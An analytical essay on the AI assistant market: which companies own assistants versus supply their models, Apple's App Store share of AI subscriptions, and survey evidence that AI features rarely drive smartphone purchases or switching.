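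This reply is strongest for requests that depend on recent messages or on what the owner is looking at. An agent on a server cannot act on "tell them I'll be late" without knowing who "they" are. The reply is weaker for tasks such as finding a washing machine that fits a given space, where the agent needs three measurements and a budget.

Where a model runs also matters less than who can give it the information. Siri AI already sends harder requests to servers. Apple's advantage comes from its control over permissions, so moving agents to the cloud would not by itself remove it.

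### When one company owns the assistant and another supplies the model

The company whose name is on an assistant may not have made the model behind it. Copilot's work features run on OpenAI's models, Amazon built Alexa+ partly on Anthropic's Claude, and Apple trained Siri AI's models with help from Google's models. An Echo owner who talks to Alexa+ may therefore be using Claude without having chosen it or knowing it.

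Phones have layers too, since Samsung sells hardware that runs Google's operating system. But phone owners would notice if Samsung replaced Android, because their apps might stop working. The company that owns an assistant can change the model behind it overnight, and users may notice only that the answers are a little better or worse. Supplying the model can bring in money, but it gives the supplier little control over users. The company that owns the interface keeps their accounts and histories and decides which model answers their questions.

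A device maker can also profit from an assistant it does not own. Apple takes 30% of what people pay for AI subscriptions through the App Store in the first year and 15% after that, according to PYMNTS's *Apple’s AI Catch-Up Plan Turns Siri Into a Gatekeeper*. On a $20 monthly subscription, Apple would receive $6 a month and later $3, without paying to run the model. PYMNTS reports that before Siri AI's release, iPhone users were ten percentage points more likely than Android users to prefer ChatGPT. It argues that Apple is trying to ensure people keep using its devices to reach every model, whether or not Apple's own is the best.

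"Winning" can therefore mean several things. OpenAI could have the assistant that most iPhone owners rely on while Apple takes a share of their subscription payments and sells them their next phone. Anthropic could have few consumers and still earn money when people use other companies' assistants built on its models. A forecast that iPhone and Android will "win" AI could be right about phone sales but wrong about which assistants people use. The device argument is about that second question, which neither Apple's profits nor the origin of its models can settle.

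### Whether AI affects which phone people buy

Most surveys suggest that few people care enough about an assistant to choose a phone for it. If they did, the phone and the assistant would be a single choice. In spring 2026, YouGov asked 2,407 American smartphone owners for CNET what would make them upgrade. Only 12% chose AI features, according to MacRumors' *Few Smartphone Owners Care About Foldables or AI, Survey Suggests* (2026). Price came first with 55%, followed by battery life with 52%, storage with 38% and camera features with 27%.

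The result was almost the same a year earlier, when 11% chose AI and only 3% were willing to pay extra for it, according to EMARKETER's *Interest in on-device AI continues to decline, consumers aren’t willing to pay*. The market research firm NIQ found in *AI Driven Upgrade Cycle Expected to Fuel 8% Telecom Growth in 2026* that 9% of consumers buy phones for better performance from AI.

Other survey questions produce higher figures. MacTech (2026) reports that UBS, a bank, surveyed more than 7,500 smartphone users in the United States, Britain, Germany, China and Japan, and 24% said they would upgrade sooner for Apple's AI features, five points lower than before. Another 31% said the features made no difference to them. In India, the research firm CMR found that 59% named strong AI features as part of what makes a good smartphone, ahead of price and battery life, and 25% would put AI first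 when choosing between two similarly priced phones.

The wording of the questions probably explains part of this range. It is easy to agree that AI makes a phone better, because agreeing commits people to nothing. CNET's question is closer to a real decision, since people had to say what would make them upgrade. Buyers' accounts of their actual purchases point the same way. In the year to March 2025, 40% of iPhone buyers replaced their phone because of a problem with the old one and 27% because it was lost, stolen or broken, according to CIRP figures reported by AppleInsider. Only 13% named new features of any kind. That was before Siri AI, but *What Can Make Increasingly Longer iPhone Holders Upgrade Faster?* (Levin and Lowitz, 2026) repeated in August that owners replace iPhones mainly because the old ones stop working well.

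These surveys are mostly about when people will buy a phone, not whether they would switch from Android to iPhone. In a July 2026 poll on Android Authority, almost 60% of respondents said they would not change systems for better AI, another 14% said they were too invested in their current one, and about 27% said they would consider it (*Survey says Android users won't jump ship to iPhone*, 2026). Anyone reading the site could vote, and its readers care more about phones than most people do. The share of people who ever switch for this reason is likely to be far lower than 27%.

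The research company IDC (2026) expects AI to matter more in future. It argues that a Siri that works the same way across a person's Apple products will make those products harder to leave, and that owners of older iPhones now have a stronger reason to upgrade. An assistant could keep people on iPhones even if nobody bought their first iPhone for it. Someone who relies on Siri to find things in old messages might hesitate to move to Android, where Siri isn't available.

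iPhone sales in Britain and Ireland could help test whether Siri AI leads people to upgrade. The two countries share a language and many of the same shops, but Apple has withheld Siri AI from Irish iPhones because Ireland is in the EU. If upgrades rose clearly more in Britain than in Ireland after September 2026, and prices had changed similarly in both countries, Siri AI would be a plausible reason.

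People can care about AI even if it has little influence on which phone they buy. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day can run it on the cheapest Android phone in the shop or on a new iPhone, so it gives them no reason to choose one over the other.
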